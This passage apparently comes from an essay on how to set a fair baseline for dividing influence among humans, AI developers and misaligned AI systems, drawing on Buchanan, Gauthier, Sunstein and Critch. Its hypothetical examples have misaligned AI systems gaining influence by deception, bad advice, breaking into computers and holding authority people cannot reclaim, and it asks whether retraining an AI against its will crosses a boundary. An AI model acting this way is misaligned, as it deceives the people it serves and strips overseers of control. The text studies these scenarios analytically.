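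The two starting points can lead to very different results. Suppose misaligned systems got all of their 10% by deception. If conflict would halve both shares and bargaining power is equal, Buchanan's approach gives the systems 30%, which is the 5% they would keep after a conflict plus half of the 50% saved by avoiding one. Gauthier's approach first removes the 10% and doesn't count what the systems could destroy, so they get only a share of whatever cooperation adds. If their work would raise total resources from 100 to 120, an equal division of the extra 20 gives humans 110 and the systems 10, or about 8% of the total.

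Gauthier's view best fits the earliest of the three dates, before anybody could have used AI to gain at others' expense. But he would let people keep honest gains, so the shares at that date would only be the starting point for the calculation.

Gauthier's proviso, his test of whether a gain is honest, forbids making someone worse off while also benefiting from them. You make someone worse off if they would have done better without you, and you benefit from them if you do better than you would have without them. In his example, someone dumps waste in a river and kills the fish of a person living downstream. Surprisingly, the polluter doesn't violate the proviso, because he would be just as well off if nobody lived downstream.

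By the same reasoning, a company that puts drivers out of work with robots it trained on its own data may have done nothing wrong, since it would be at least as well off if the drivers had never existed. But a company that trains a model on a writer's articles and then takes away her readers would violate the proviso, because it needed her work. Much of the influence people could lose through gradual disempowerment might therefore count as fairly gained.

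### Objections to Gauthier

Hubin and Lambeth (1988), in *Providing for Rights*, point out that it is unclear how long an absence we should imagine when applying the proviso. If absence means that the person never existed, parents could treat their children terribly without making them worse off, because the children would not exist without them. If the absence is brief, almost everyone who loses a competition is worse off because of the winner. On the first reading, humans could also do nearly anything to AI systems without violating the proviso, because those systems would not exist without humans.

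The test also excuses harm that somebody else would otherwise have caused. Hubin and Lambeth imagine a cruel slave owner whose only neighbour is even crueller. If the slaves would otherwise belong to the neighbour, then by this test the first owner hasn't made them worse off. AI developers in a race could use the same excuse.

In other cases the proviso forbids too much. It would forbid a bounty hunter from capturing a criminal for a fee, because the bounty hunter benefits by making the criminal worse off. It might also forbid people from seizing a misaligned system's computers and putting them to better use. Hubin and Lambeth suggest avoiding such results by applying the proviso only to a world in which everyone obeys it, but the reference date matters most when someone has already violated it.

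Torek disputes that holding something first gives you a claim to it. He imagines food that falls from the sky and bounces off people's heads. If you take the food that bounced off mine, you gain nothing from my existence, since you could have picked it up off the ground if I didn't exist. The proviso therefore doesn't forbid you to take it. Much of the long-run future resembles this food, because nobody made the distant stars. If Torek is right, people can't claim them merely because humans held all influence when AI arrived.

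The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a contract for mutual advantage may exclude anyone who can neither contribute to cooperation nor disrupt it, such as people with severe disabilities and the global poor. If AI did nearly all work and policing, most of the public could be in this position. Developers and AI systems might then make an agreement that suited them both and excluded everyone else.

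Even people who would have been included might ask why an agreement they never made should bind them. Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all. Gauthier replied that imagining the bargain helps us discover what reason requires. In 2013 he replaced the bargaining model with a rule that selects the outcome giving the worst-placed party the largest possible fraction of what it could gain from cooperating. In the example where conflict leaves humans with 45 and the systems with 5, each could gain up to 50, so both get half of that and the split is again 70/30. The new rule still requires deciding where the parties start.

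### Is it neutral to leave things as they are?

Courts have faced this problem with wealth. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that limited bakers' working week to 60 hours. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in "Lochner's Legacy" (1987) that the judges' main mistake was about the baseline, rather than the overreach critics usually accuse them of. According to Bernstein's summary in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (2003), the judges treated markets under the common law as part of nature, although law had created them. They then judged state action against the resulting distribution, so redistribution looked like interference and inaction looked neutral.

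The choice of baseline also matters in a later case, *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* (1937), in which the Court upheld a minimum wage for women. It reasoned that when employers pay less than a living wage, the community has to support the workers and so in effect subsidises the employers. Measured against existing wages, a minimum wage takes money from employers, but measured against a living wage, the lack of a minimum wage takes money from the community.

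Bernstein disputes Sunstein's account of why the judges ruled as they did, but the point about baselines doesn't depend on the judges' motives. AI developers hold their influence partly because of laws on copyright, contracts, shareholder votes and limited liability. Someone who calls a new tax on them a taking, and calls the absence of the tax neutral, has already chosen a late baseline. Using the updated baseline means making that choice again every year.

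The argument also applies to an early date, since laws shaped who held influence in 2015 too. It has less force against humanity's total share, because humans didn't need a law to hold all influence when no AI system could hold any. It also doesn't show that every baseline is equally bad. For example, existing holdings may deserve protection because people have planned their lives around them, but someone has to give that reason and weigh it against others.

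### Boundaries as the starting point

Andrew Critch has proposed a starting point that depends on neither threats nor old shares. In *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), he argues that utility theory and bargaining theory lack the concept of a boundary, which separates a living system from its surroundings as a membrane separates a cell from the fluid around it. Bodies, minds, households and countries all have boundaries in this broad sense. If parties respect each other's boundaries by default, the disagreement point is the outcome in which they fail to agree and leave each other alone. For example, if two neighbours can't agree on a price for a garden, the sale doesn't happen and neither damages the other's property.

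There may be a reason to respect boundaries that doesn't depend on who gains. A follow-up, *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms*, uses game theory and active inference, a theory of how living things maintain themselves, to argue that it makes sense for boundaries to persist. If very different agents tend to arrive at a norm of respecting boundaries, that norm is more than a human preference. The proposal also resists manipulation better than Buchanan's does, because agents can't improve their starting point by violating a boundary.

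People can notice a break-in without a reference date, but only if they know where the boundaries are. In the three-date example, the misaligned systems' 10 points consist of 2 in resources, 5 from bad advice and 3 from authority that people can't take back. Suppose the systems got the resources by breaking into computers. If only the break-ins crossed a boundary, systems that respected boundaries would have left humans with 92% of influence. If deceiving someone also crosses the boundary of their mind, the figure is 97%. If refusing to give back authority counts too, it is 100%.

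Some boundaries also depend on the date. A person's skin is easy to locate, but national borders move, and courts are still deciding what a copyright on training material covers. Anyone who uses such boundaries as a starting point has to say which version they mean. They also have to decide whether AI systems have boundaries, because if they do, retraining a system against its will might cross one.

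### What if nobody had taken influence wrongfully?

Hubin and Lambeth describe Gauthier's initial position as the one that would exist if the parties had never violated each other's rights. This suggests a baseline with no fixed date, the share humans would now hold if no one had taken influence wrongfully. If *c*(*t*) is that share and *h*(*t*) is the actual share, the wrongful loss is *c*(*t*) − *h*(*t*).

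This baseline has clear advantages over the three dates. The reason for choosing it doesn't depend on who gains, and a developer or an AI system can't benefit from stealing just before a deadline. Elections, fair sales and gifts change the baseline along with the actual share. It also differs from the inaction baseline used for AI side effects, which would remove the effects of everything an AI system had done, harmful or not.

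Nobody can observe *c*(*t*). Suppose misaligned systems held 2 percentage points of influence at deployment, all of it stolen, and 10 points ten years later. If they would have earned the other 8 honestly even without the stolen influence, humanity's baseline is 92%. If the 8 points grew entirely out of the stolen 2, the baseline is 100%. The same records of who held how much influence are compatible with both cases.

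The uncertainty grows with time. Suppose a system stole 1% of all influence from humans, and that this 1% might otherwise have grown or shrunk relative to the rest by up to 2% a year. After ten years, it would be between 0.8% and 1.2% of all influence. After a century, it could be between 0.13% and about 7%. An estimate for an old wrong would therefore mostly reflect the estimator's assumptions.

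Instead of choosing a date, people would have to agree on which transfers were wrongful and what would have happened without them. Breaking into Hugging Face is clearly wrongful, but training a model on newspaper articles is harder to judge. People would also have to decide how far back to look, which again means choosing a date. If they looked back only to 2015, they would be accepting that year's distribution as fair, but if they tried to account for every conquest and enclosure, they would never finish. If the only question is what misaligned systems took from humanity as a whole, they can stop at the date the first such system appeared, but there is no similar stopping point for the division among humans.

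### Equal shares for everyone

A simpler alternative sets every living person's baseline at an equal share of influence, regardless of history. This avoids having to reconstruct old holdings or estimate what would have happened without a theft, but it still requires measuring who holds what today.

If only humans count, equal shares give humanity a baseline of 100%, the same as the earliest date does. The results differ greatly for developers. Suppose 8,000 people control the AI companies. Their equal share is 0.0001% of influence, so in the three-date example they have almost exactly 3 percentage points too much before transformative AI, 14 at deployment and 20 ten years later. Someone who uses equal shares to criticise developers' recent gains must also accept that the distribution was already unfair before AI changed it.

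That may well be true, but it requires a defence of equality. Buchanan avoids assuming that people start out equal, because he wants to show that even very unequal people would accept a system of rights. Someone who thinks that talent, effort or promises can justify unequal influence will reject equal shares, however convenient they are.

An elected president has far more influence than a voter, and most people don't consider that unfair. A baseline of equal influence therefore probably has to mean an equal say in how power is assigned, rather than equal power at a given moment. A developer's influence could then be acceptable if the public had freely delegated it and could take it back.

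The rule must also specify who counts, and when. If a census fixes each region's share, someone has to choose the year. The choice would matter for Africa, which had about 9% of the world's population in 1950 and has about 19% today. If shares change with population instead, groups that grow faster gain influence, and AI systems that can copy themselves would gain the most if they counted as persons.

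Finally, if people are free to sell, give away or delegate their influence, equal shares will soon become unequal, even if nobody cheats. Repeatedly restoring equality would cancel those choices, but a rule that lets them stand has to specify when everyone first received an equal share.
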